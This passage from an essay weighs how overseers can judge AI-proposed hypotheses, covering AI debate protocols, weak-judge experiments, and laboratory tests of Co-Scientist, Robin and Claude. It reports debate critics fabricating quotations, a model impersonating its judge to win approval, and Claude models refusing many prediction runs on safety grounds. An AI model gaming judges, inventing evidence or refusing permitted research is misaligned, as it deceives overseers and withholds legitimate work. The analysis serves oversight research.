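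This might be a minor gap if AI systems were better than people mainly at calculation, as the early theory of debate assumed. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think the advantage of AI systems more likely lies in what the systems have learned. They suggest that AlphaFold has learned something about the proteins that nature produces, which lets it do well on a problem that is intractable in general. If they are right, debates about new hypotheses will often end at leaves like the doctor's.

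If the doctor rejected every such leaf, the debate would throw out many true hypotheses. The doctor would do better to treat the leaf as a forecast and look up how often similar forecasts have come true. This track record has to come from claims the system made in debates, not from forecasts it made when it had no debate to win, because training that rewards winning will favour reporting a resemblance whenever doing so wins the debate.

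Wrong verdicts at the leaves could also do more damage than one would expect. In ordinary online learning, where a program predicts labels one at a time and sees the answer after each, its error rate can fall to roughly the share of those answers that are wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that learning from debate can be much more fragile. They construct problems where a learner with a perfect judge can limit itself to *d* mistakes, but *k* wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to *d* × *k*. These are worst cases again, but a judge who has to guess about resemblances will give many wrong verdicts.

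### Long arguments with a hidden flaw

Debate can also fail when every final subclaim is easy to judge. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of human judges, and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers published as a challenge. A quick test proves that it has prime factors smaller than itself. A dishonest debater who denies this can pick a number *X* and claim both that there are no prime factors below *X* and that there are none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. But an opponent who could always point to a false one could use that ability to find the factors, and no quick method for finding them is publicly known, so the opponent can reply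 only that there is a mistake somewhere.

A defender of gene G could similarly build an argument from 200 subclaims about cell types, doses and mouse strains, one of which is false and invalidates the argument. A judge who checked ten at random would find the false one 5% of the time. An honest argument of the same length would look much the same, since nearly every step the judge checked would hold up in both. Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that distinguishes dishonest arguments from honest ones and did not find one. Their honest arguments were long too, with about 30 steps when less than half of the argument had been written out. If 30 independent steps are each 96% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 29%.

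*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this by changing who has to find the flaw. The prover splits the hypothesis into subclaims, as before. Its opponent, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability of being true and doesn't have to attack any of them. The prover must then pick a subclaim whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and a human judgment settles the debate at the last step.

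Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover does the same at the next level, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error, so it gets almost no reward for hiding a flaw from both sides.

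Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold its own on average against any dishonest prover with computing effort not much greater than the prover's. The effort does grow steeply with the number of subclaims at each split, by a factor of 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. For an honest prover to win, three things have to be true. The prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, the human must judge the last step correctly, and the argument must be *stable*. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong,

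Pr(conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* × *ε*

One example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds did, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be flawed before the majority disappeared, so *ρ* is 4. If a conclusion needs all 20 of its subclaims to be true, *ρ* is 20. The theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) in a debate with *d* rounds of splitting. With three rounds, that minimum is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/160,000 for the conclusion with 20 subclaims, which gives the prover very little to learn from.

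When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects the hypothesis even if it is true. For someone about to act on a hypothesis, rejecting a true one is safer than accepting a false one, but many explanations in biology are chains in which every link has to hold, so the protocol may reject true ones. It also does not help the doctor faced with a resemblance, because it too ends in a judgment that a human has to get right.

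### Experiments with weaker judges

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and no critic responds. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) recounts that judges did better with debate, but that the experimenters had made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used a fairer baseline, a strong model that argues for whatever answer it finds best. In two studies with human judges, the extra forms of assistance gave no overall advantage over consulting that model.

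Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, kept the fairer baseline and used AI judges. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a copy of it agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. They measured the gain over consultancy in points of macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions:

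| Task | Debating model | Judge | Problems the debater solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

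The first two pairs have almost the same gap in problem-solving ability but very different gains. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Where debate helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique is nearly as good and takes less work. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The need to check objections is still worrying for hypotheses, because a judge can run a program on the input that supposedly breaks it, but has no comparable test for a resemblance.

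*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between two statements about a little-known development in science or technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

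This result supports debate less strongly than the title suggests. The debate group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing, so people who answered at random the second time would also have improved. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 people, too few to show that its 57.6% accuracy after the debate was better than guessing. Participants' confidence was more informative, since three-quarters of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right. With AI judges and no planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop may be due to chance.

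Both of these experiments used debaters that had not been trained to win, but Kenton and colleagues trained theirs. They added a critic to the mathematics experiment in which the model had learned to impersonate its judge, and scored the critic by the share of votes the solver lost. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% when a program with the right answers replaced the judge. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lowest and highest figures, and accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability matters more than the two-point gain, because without the right answers, researchers can't tell when to stop training.

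The critics had to be restrained, however. Without a word limit, they won almost every debate by writing at length, and when the judge was even weaker, they made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic on the right answers, rewarding it for convincing the judge of the truth. That critic improved only slowly, although one trained just to classify solutions learned to do so accurately, so a weak judge may be hard to convince of the truth.

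Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, small groups of people who voted after a debate, with votes weighted by confidence, went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Expanding panels of AI judges from three members to seven brought no significant gain. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) offers a likely reason. In panels of copies of one small model, the correlation between the judges' errors was about 0.95 on one benchmark. At that level, seven judges give barely more independent information than one.

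None of these experiments used a research hypothesis whose truth was still unknown. The mathematics, code and logic problems had known answers, and the statements about science concerned developments that specialists already understood. Experimenters need known answers to score the judges, but they could get them from hypotheses that a laboratory has tested but not yet published. Until someone does this, the case for using debate to judge new hypotheses is an extrapolation from easier questions.

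### When the hypothesis is about AI safety itself

Alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, is a hard case because some of its ideas can't be tested quickly. It is also a pressing case because AI already leads some AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervised and approved the result. The person could approve the result without understanding it. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading laboratory using debate or similar methods in production.

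Suppose an AI system had proposed prover-estimator debate. The proposal would contain at least three claims. The first is that the theorem follows from its assumptions, which mathematicians can check. The second is that training this way reduces reward hacking on mathematics problems, which a laboratory could test with an experiment like the one at Google DeepMind. The third is that the method would keep future, more capable systems honest on questions no human can check. People most want to rely on this third claim, but nobody can test it before those systems exist.

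The case against relying on such an idea starts from that third claim. Christiano and colleagues fear that a method that works on systems of roughly human ability could soon fail, with little warning and little time to develop another. Success with today's models would then be the wrong evidence for judging more capable ones. The system's training may also have rewarded ideas that alignment researchers found convincing, and their approval is a poor guide where they have no results to learn from. An error could also spread, because the laboratory would use the method to train the next model, which would propose the next methods. Bodkin and colleagues warn that flaws introduced into a trained model this way are expensive to remove and may escape detection.

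However, human ideas about alignment have the same weakness. People invented debate but discovered the problem of obfuscated arguments only through experiments with human debaters. People also wrote the first version of the prover-estimator paper, whose main theorem was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. If safety researchers refused every AI-generated idea that people can't fully follow, they would lose that help, while developers could go on using AI to make models more capable.

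Some worries about incentives can also be tested experimentally. Kenton and colleagues instructed their solver to give wrong answers, but training for the judge's approval overrode the instruction and brought accuracy close to its usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, since a bad aim a model acquired in training might be harder to remove than one in its instructions.

The arguments in favour seem good enough to justify testing AI-proposed alignment ideas as freely as any others, but they don't justify relying on the untestable part of an idea just because its author has a good record or its argument is persuasive. Before relying on that part, people need an argument they can follow themselves, whether the idea came from an AI or a human.

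### Experiments that nobody can persuade

Someone who holds that only the test matters can reply that a rationale has no effect on bacteria. However well a system has learned to please its judges, the laboratory can see whether compound 3 kills the bacterium. The results at Google DeepMind also support this reply, since the program that had the answers produced a better model than any judge did.

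The reply is right when a decisive test exists, but a system can exploit a weakness in a test without persuading anyone. The program at Google DeepMind checked only final answers, so it would have rewarded a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The laboratory's experiment has a similar weakness if useless compounds also glow. An overseer can learn whether a system is likely to exploit such a weakness by asking what its training rewarded.

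Persuasive rationales can also mislead scientists before the experiment, when they choose what to test. Suppose ten of the 100 compounds on the list work, and an honest ranking would put six of them among the 20 that the laboratory can test. If the scientists instead choose the compounds with the most eloquent rationales, and eloquence is unrelated to truth, they can expect only two of the 20 to work. The laboratory would then miss four working compounds that the honest ranking would have included, even if every experiment gave a correct result.

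## What happened when AI hypotheses were tested in the laboratory

Since 2025, several groups have published experiments testing AI-generated hypotheses. To work out a hit rate from these experiments, an overseer would want to know how many hypotheses the system produced, who chose which to test, how many passed, and how often hypotheses from another source would have passed the same test. The published reports usually include only some of this information.

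### A tournament with a language model as judge

Google's Co-Scientist is made up of agents, which are copies of the language model Gemini 2.0 with different instructions and jobs. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they work together. A scientist types in a research goal. One agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating a debate among experts. Another peer-reviews each hypothesis, breaking it into assumptions and checking them separately. A third runs a tournament in which the model compares hypotheses in pairs and picks the better one. A fourth combines, simplifies or extends the top-ranked hypotheses. Its new versions must also compete in the tournament, so a bad revision can't displace a good original. The last agent summarises recurring faults, and the system adds this summary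 to the other agents' instructions. The model's weights stay the same throughout.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every new hypothesis starts at 1,200. In the usual version of the system, a hypothesis rated *a* should beat one rated *b* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400))

A hypothesis rated 1,400 should therefore win 76% of its matches against new ones. The top hypotheses are compared in debates of several turns, while weaker ones get a single comparison.

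Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's hypotheses rose the longer it ran. On 15 hard goals, they also overtook the ratings of the best guesses by the biologists who had set the goals. But Gemini judged the matches that determined these ratings, so the rise shows that later hypotheses appealed more to Gemini, and plausible explanations easily mislead AI judges. The reviewing agent was also unreliable without a search tool, giving already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10, compared with 2.38 when it could search. Biologists also ranked the outputs of four AI systems on 11 of the goals, without knowing which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist came first, but its average rank of 2.36 was close to the 2.5 expected from random ranking.

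### Drugs for leukaemia

For the main laboratory test, Gottweis and colleagues had Co-Scientist search 2,300 approved drugs for new uses against cancer, then concentrated on acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive cancer of the white blood cells. Oncologists picked five of the 30 highest-ranked candidates, favouring drugs that act on several of the processes behind relapse. Three of the five, binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin, stopped leukaemia cells from thriving in a dish.

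That is a good score, but all three drugs already had some evidence behind them. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, had been through a mid-stage trial in AML, where it did little for heavily pretreated patients whose cancer had a particular mutation. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. But when the group later asked which patients the drug would suit, the system recommended it for frail, heavily pretreated ones, because it avoids a dangerous interaction with common antifungal medicines. The reasoning about interactions may well be right, but these patients are much like the ones the drug did little for in the earlier trial.

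The second round was stricter. Co-Scientist had to list drugs that nobody had repurposed for AML and that had no preclinical evidence against it, and it received no expert feedback while it did so. Experts then reviewed the list and took three drugs to the laboratory. One of them, KIRA6, worked. It blocks a protein called IRE1α, which other researchers had already studied in AML, though not with this drug. The group measured the concentration of KIRA6 that halved cell growth in four lines of leukaemia cells and in one line of non-cancerous blood cells, TK6, which served as the control. A lower concentration means that the cells are more sensitive:

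| Cells | Concentration that halves growth (nanomolar) | Sensitivity relative to the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 | 18 times |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 | 1.25 times |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | 1 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 | about a fifth |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 | about a tenth |

In two of the four leukaemia lines, a dose strong enough to hold back the cancer would have done more damage to the control cells. KIRA6 looks promising against one kind of AML cell and poor against most of the others. The two failures are also less clear than they seem, because Gottweis and colleagues report a limited effect on MOLM-13 cells, the line on which KIRA6 also did worst.

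They also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, most were synergistic, meaning that the drugs had a greater effect together than their separate effects would predict. In KG-1a cells, some combinations were synergistic and others were antagonistic, meaning that one drug weakened another. Nobody tested random combinations of similar drugs, so it is hard to say how much synergy to expect without Co-Scientist's selection.

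The same gap affects the single drugs. Four of the eight worked, but many drugs will slow cancer cells in a dish if the dose is high enough. If half of all approved drugs would have passed these tests, eight drugs picked at random would on average include four that worked. The TK6 cells are a control for whether a drug spares healthy tissue, not for whether Co-Scientist chooses drugs better than chance. The group repeated each experiment three times, which makes the measurements more reliable but does not resolve this question.

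A caption in the paper reads, "All hypotheses generated by Co-Scientist were subsequently verified". The paper's results contradict this unless "verified" means "tested" and "all hypotheses" refers only to the few that experts selected.

### The system's targets against a scientist's

A study of liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver, came closer to a fair comparison. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how fibrosis might depend on epigenomic changes, which alter the activity of genes without altering their sequence. It suggested blocking three targets: the HDAC family of enzymes, the enzyme DNMT1, and the protein BRD4. For comparison, Gary Peltz, the Stanford scientist who led the work, chose two other targets from the literature. One of them, EZH2, was well supported, since blocking it had reduced liver fibrosis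 in two kinds of mice.

The group tested all five on organoids, tiny clusters of human liver cells grown from stem cells. They engineered the cells to glow when they produced collagen, the main material of scars. Then they added a protein that causes scarring, together with a drug, and measured the glow over the following days. They also counted the cells, to identify any drug that dimmed the glow by killing them. Three drugs that had blocked scarring in the group's earlier work did so again, which showed that the test could detect a drug that works.

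Vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks HDACs, and all three BRD4 drugs prevented the scarring without harming the cells. The DNMT1 drug failed and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's targets worked. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) contrasts this result with Peltz's "decades of expertise" and calls it a positive example.

The comparison between the system's targets and Peltz's was small. Only two of the five targets worked, and both were the system's, but that would happen 30% of the time even if success had nothing to do with who chose the target. The group also tried three drugs against BRD4, one of the system's targets, but only one against each of Peltz's, so a good target of his could have failed because the drug was poor. Peltz is also only one scientist, and another might have chosen better targets.

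Critics also doubted that the ideas were new. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist in February 2025 that the drugs were all "well established to be antifibrotic". In the same article, reposted as Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, Peltz replied in effect that his own choices had more evidence behind them and still failed. They can both be right. If O'Reilly is right, the drugs were already promising candidates before Co-Scientist ranked them. The result would then show that the system can choose well among known leads, which is useful to a laboratory but is weak evidence that it can find unfamiliar ones.

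### A match with an unpublished finding

The most famous Co-Scientist result involved no new experiment. José Penadés, Tiago Dias da Costa and their colleagues at Imperial College London study pieces of DNA that move between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. One family is the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or cf-PICIs. A phage is a virus that infects bacteria, with a shell that contains DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of phage infects only a few kinds of bacteria, but cf-PICIs, which make their own shells, are found in many species. For years nobody knew how they got into so many.

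The Imperial team found that the shells attach themselves to the tails of different phages. This finding was still unpublished, because of a pending patent, when they gave Co-Scientist the research question, an introduction and a list of references, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Two days later it returned five explanations in order of priority, and the first was that cf-PICIs take tails from a variety of phages. Penadés emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

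Like much of the press coverage, Live Science's *Google's AI 'co-scientist' cracked 10-year superbug problem in just 2 days* left out an important detail that New Scientist had found. Co-Scientist had been given a 2023 paper by the same team on how this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At that time the team thought that an element could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later discovered that it can also pick up tails floating outside the cell. To reach the right answer, the system only had to drop the same-cell restriction, and New Scientist suggested that it may have missed the restriction. Gottweis and colleagues write that the system had "only minimal background information", which understates what it was given, since its reading list included the 2023 paper.

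The objection is strong, but it doesn't make the result worthless. Penadés said that everything had been published "but in different bits", and that the system put them together. The team gave the same problem to other AI systems then on the market, and none found the answer. Some failed even when given the paper that described it, so the reading list did not make the answer obvious to every model. If Co-Scientist succeeded because it ignored an assumption that had held the specialists back, ignoring such assumptions is still useful in a source of hypotheses, provided somebody tests them. Van den Essen's doubts about the Jacobian conjecture had similarly pointed a specialist away from the answer.

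This case is very weak evidence of how often the system's hypotheses are right, though. It is one question, which the team chose because they knew the answer. People who know an answer may also unintentionally hint at it through what they put in an introduction and which papers they cite. In *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, Gottweis, Penades and colleagues (2025) report that some of the five hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories, but a new line of research can still end in a false hypothesis. The system also did not do ten years' work in two days, because much of that decade went into the experiments that proved the idea, and those would still have been necessary.

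### Robin and a drug for failing eyesight

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, published a second system, Robin, in the same week of May 2026. Robin also analyses experimental results and uses them to suggest the next experiments. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that Robin runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

FutureHouse asked the AI system Robin for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Certain cells at the back of the eye clear away debris by engulfing it, and Robin proposed strengthening this process with drugs called ROCK inhibitors. Researchers tested compounds on cells in rounds, and one ROCK inhibitor, ripasudil, increased engulfing more than any other compound in the experiment. The preprint, *Robin* (2025), acknowledges that other researchers had already suggested ROCK inhibitors for the wet form of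 the disease, but describes Robin as the first to propose using them to increase engulfing in the dry form.

Some compound always comes top of a list, so a top ranking does not show a high hit rate. The winner of a noisy comparison also tends to owe part of its lead to luck, so an overseer should expect a smaller effect when somebody repeats the test. FutureHouse did go beyond this comparison, and *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports validation in primary human retinal cells, which come from human tissue and are closer to a patient's eye than a long-established laboratory line. But better debris clearance by cells in a dish does not establish that a patient would see better.

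In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's makers said the discovery was not yet a "move-37" moment, referring to the move with which the program AlphaGo astonished professional Go players in 2016. Some people had called the idea obvious in retrospect, and one of the makers welcomed this as a sign that they believed it. That response is reasonable if the aim is to help patients, but an overseer can learn little from this case about how to handle ideas that experts can't follow even after seeing them. Robin's other suggestion, KL001, looks less obvious. It is an experimental drug that would improve the engulfing by changing the cells' daily rhythm.

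Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both systems' papers as "largely straightforward" claims that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. Such hypotheses are easy to state and quick to test in cells, so they are a sensible place to start. The literature also offers the most clues for hypotheses of this kind.

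### Designed proteins and an unexplained enzyme

The counts are much better in protein design. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, such as a molecule on the surface of a virus. In results from August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets. Between 22% and 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%.

The share of designs that work is the more informative figure, because testing more designs raises the chance of success on a target without raising that share. Suppose an ordinary method has a hit rate of 12% and a laboratory tests 20 designs for each target. If the designs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92%, so the laboratory would expect to succeed on about 14 of 15 targets. A laboratory using such a method could therefore match Claude's score on targets by testing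 enough designs.

A rate of 22% to 35% is about twice the usual one, the clearest sign in these cases that an AI system can choose better than the alternatives. But the usual rate comes from other projects, which may have had harder targets or stricter definitions of binding. A laboratory could remove this doubt by testing designs from an ordinary method alongside Claude's, on the same targets and in the same week. A protein can also bind its target perfectly and still be useless as a medicine.

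Protein binders are a good case for the view that only the test matters, because a laboratory can easily measure whether a protein sticks to its target. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. Scientists do not yet understand how the new system works, so this result leaves more unexplained than the binders do.

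Biologists can investigate the enzyme regardless of what led the agents to it, as astronomers did with Bell Burnell's pulsar. Until they do, the claim that the system exists has more support than any claim about its function. To judge how good the agents are at this work, an overseer would need to know how many candidate systems they proposed and how many of those turned out to be real, rather than how many agents there were.

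### When software also checked the results

All these counts depend on the assumption that somebody could tell a success from a failure. In 2023 that assumption led to a dispute about new materials. Google DeepMind had used a program called GNoME to predict stable materials, and A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California, tried to make materials that computers had predicted. Robots mixed and heated powders, and software used X-ray measurements to decide whether the products were the intended materials. A-Lab announced that it had made around 40 new materials.

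Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, examined the results in 2024 and concluded that none of the materials was new. A material can fail to be new because the software misidentified the powder or because chemists had already made it. If Palgrave is right, his reinterpretation of the measurements reduced the number of successes from about 40 to zero, although the powders had not changed.

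This is a real case of the problem that Mizrahi's rule addresses, which arises when a laboratory lets an automated system both generate ideas and test them. As with the glowing compounds, repeating the same test would not have helped. Palgrave still thinks AI has "a huge amount to contribute to science" if it works with experts in each field.

The dispute also shows that an overseer has to define success before measuring how often a system achieves it. Success could mean that the robots made a powder, that the powder is the intended material, or that nobody had made this material before, and a system can have a different success rate for each.

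### Results that take years

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with the help of AI, shows how slow feedback from patients can be. The company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, on September 9, 2026. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. By then, the company will probably have replaced the AI systems that helped find the drug, so the trial will reveal little about the newer ones.

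Drugs that work in cells may not work in patients. Guan and colleagues point out that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in clinical trials because they were unsafe or didn't work. Gottweis and colleagues similarly warn that the body may not absorb their leukaemia drugs well enough, or that a tumour's surroundings may protect it from them. If half of a system's compounds pass tests in cells and one in ten of those goes on to help patients, only 5% of the compounds tested help patients.

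### Hypotheses missing from the count

The oncologists saw 30 leukaemia candidates and tested five. Three worked and two failed. Nobody knows whether the other 25 work, so anywhere from three to 28 of the 30 could be active.

The oncologists' skill also affects the score. Suppose that only six of the 30 drugs were active. Five picked at random would include one active drug on average, and three or more only about 4% of the time. Oncologists who are good at spotting promising drugs would pick three or more much more often. In that case, the 60% success rate would belong to Co-Scientist and the oncologists together, and a laboratory that used the system without them would have less success. The oncologists may also have passed over the best drugs on the list. The results are consistent with either possibility. Even if we ignore the effect of selection, four successes in eight single drugs are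 compatible with a true rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. Choosing among the combination therapies took an expert only about three hours.

People also chose the problems. By February 2025, Co-Scientist had worked on 203 research goals, but the paper in Nature describes laboratory evidence for only three problems. Gottweis and colleagues explain that large-scale testing was infeasible, which is fair, since experiments cost far more than hypotheses. But readers can't tell whether the three are typical. Maria Liakata, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons in 2025 that Google's work was "more of a showcase paper", and that other scientists could not easily repeat it without Google's help. Google DeepMind now gives some independent scientists access to Co-Scientist and money for experiments. Their results could provide much of the missing evidence, but only if they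 publish their failures too.

Results are easier to judge when the list of problems is fixed in advance, as in a recent test in mathematics. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge set ten unpublished research problems, so that no model could have seen them in training. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, solved six in the week allowed, and readers also know that it did not solve the other four. Laboratory scientists cannot work that quickly, but they can list their hypotheses before the first experiment and report what happened to each.

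Unpublished failures may also make the systems worse. If laboratories report only the AI hypotheses that succeed, later systems will draw on a literature even more biased toward positive results. Gottweis and colleagues list the lack of access to negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations.

The oncologists favoured drugs with a mechanism that made sense to them, which makes it harder to learn about opaque hypotheses from these cases. A drug supported only by a score, as compound 3 was, would probably never have reached the laboratory. The leukaemia results are evidence about AI hypotheses that came with reasons experts found convincing. They do not show whether the drugs the experts turned down would have done any worse.

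## Whether experts or models can pick the good hypotheses before a test

Nobody can tell whether the oncologists chose the best of Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs. Other researchers have studied this kind of choice more directly. In some studies, experts or models predict the result of an experiment, and the researchers compare the prediction with the actual result. In others, experts or models rate how novel, sound or likely to be true an idea is, and the researchers compare the ratings with one another. Ratings are easier to collect because nobody has to run an experiment, but comparing them cannot show that any of them is right.

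### Predicting results in the natural sciences

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about the results of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. They drew the questions only from papers that appeared after March 2025, so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Each question described the set-up and the measurements but left out the result. About 40% of the questions were multiple-choice, and the rest asked for a number or a short explanation. Specialists, three-quarters of them with doctorates, answered questions in their own subfields. Fifteen models also answered questions, without web access. The newest were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which now have successors.

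The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and the experts about 20%. Both results are poor, given that someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions, which had three or four options, and left the rest blank would score roughly 10% to 13%. The experts did worst in chemistry, getting only 9% right, compared with 23% in biology and 26% in physics.

But the experts could tell which of their answers were more likely to be right. They rated from 1 to 5 how predictable each result was without running the experiment. They were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The experts were therefore well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matched how often they were right. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

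An overseer would therefore learn much more from the experts, even though their average was no better. The experts scored 20% overall, so the group of results they predicted well can have been at most about a fifth of the total. Out of 100 proposed experiments, they might pick 10 or 20 whose results they could predict fairly reliably, and the laboratory could spend its money on the others. A model that predicts 20 of the 100 correctly, without indicating which 20, would not save the laboratory any money.

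The models also did better on the results that the experts considered predictable. A person may therefore be better than the model at identifying when its predictions are useful. When experts supplied relevant facts from earlier papers, the models' accuracy rose by about three percentage points, but it usually fell when the models chose the facts themselves.

It is hard to know how far newer models have changed this. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) describes a growing collection of laboratory experiments whose results stay hidden until a model has committed to a prediction. But Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 ended most of their runs by refusing on safety grounds, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine, so those runs don't show whether the models could have predicted the results. Only 28 tasks have scores from all 13 model set-ups, while 94 have scores from all 11 set-ups that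 exclude these two models.

### Choosing the better of two ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tested whether a model could answer an easier question about AI research. The model was given a goal and two methods, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, and had to pick the one that did better on most of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers and gave it a tool for searching the earlier literature. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one idea that had appeared after the model's own training data ended.

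Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored 52%. Wen and colleagues treat this as no better than chance, which is a little harsh, because they gave the model each pair once in each order and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would have scored only 25%.

They also compared the trained system with people on 45 pairs about language models, each judged by five experts. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Using only the best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, would have raised the experts' score to just 27. The system's lead is promising but uncertain, because with so few pairs its true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 50% to 77%. The experts agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. Each sided with the majority 75% of the time on average, compared with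 69% for five people tossing coins. The coin-toss figure is above 50% because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

One of the results bears directly on whether to demand reasons. Wen and colleagues trained other versions of GPT-4.1 to write out their reasoning before answering, and these scored only 48%. The likely cause is that they learned from reasoning the untrained model had written, which was often unsound. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, had more success with reasons. Their much smaller model chose the better of two ideas 77.1% of the time when it gave only a verdict, and 71.4% when it also explained itself. GPT-5, without special training, managed 61.1%. (Their main test used ideas from the same years as the training examples, so it was less clearly a forecast.)

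In both studies, verdicts given without reasons were more accurate than verdicts given with them. An overseer who insisted on reasons would have lost some accuracy and still could not have been sure that those reasons had produced the verdict.

Even an accuracy of 64% or 77% would help a laboratory that can test only 20 of 100 compounds. Suppose again that ten of the compounds work, and that the scores of the working and useless compounds follow bell curves of the same width. Testing 20 compounds at random would find two that work, on average. Testing the top 20 from a ranking that puts a working compound above a useless one 64% of the time would find three or four, and at 77% it would find about five.

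### Learning from experimental records

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, studied a problem similar to the laboratory's. They collected the results of 2,653 experiments on how to train and run AI models. They then had Claude Opus 5 pick three experiments out of every 16, about the same share as 20 out of 100. Because the researchers already had all the results, they could measure how far the best of its three picks fell short of the best of the 16.

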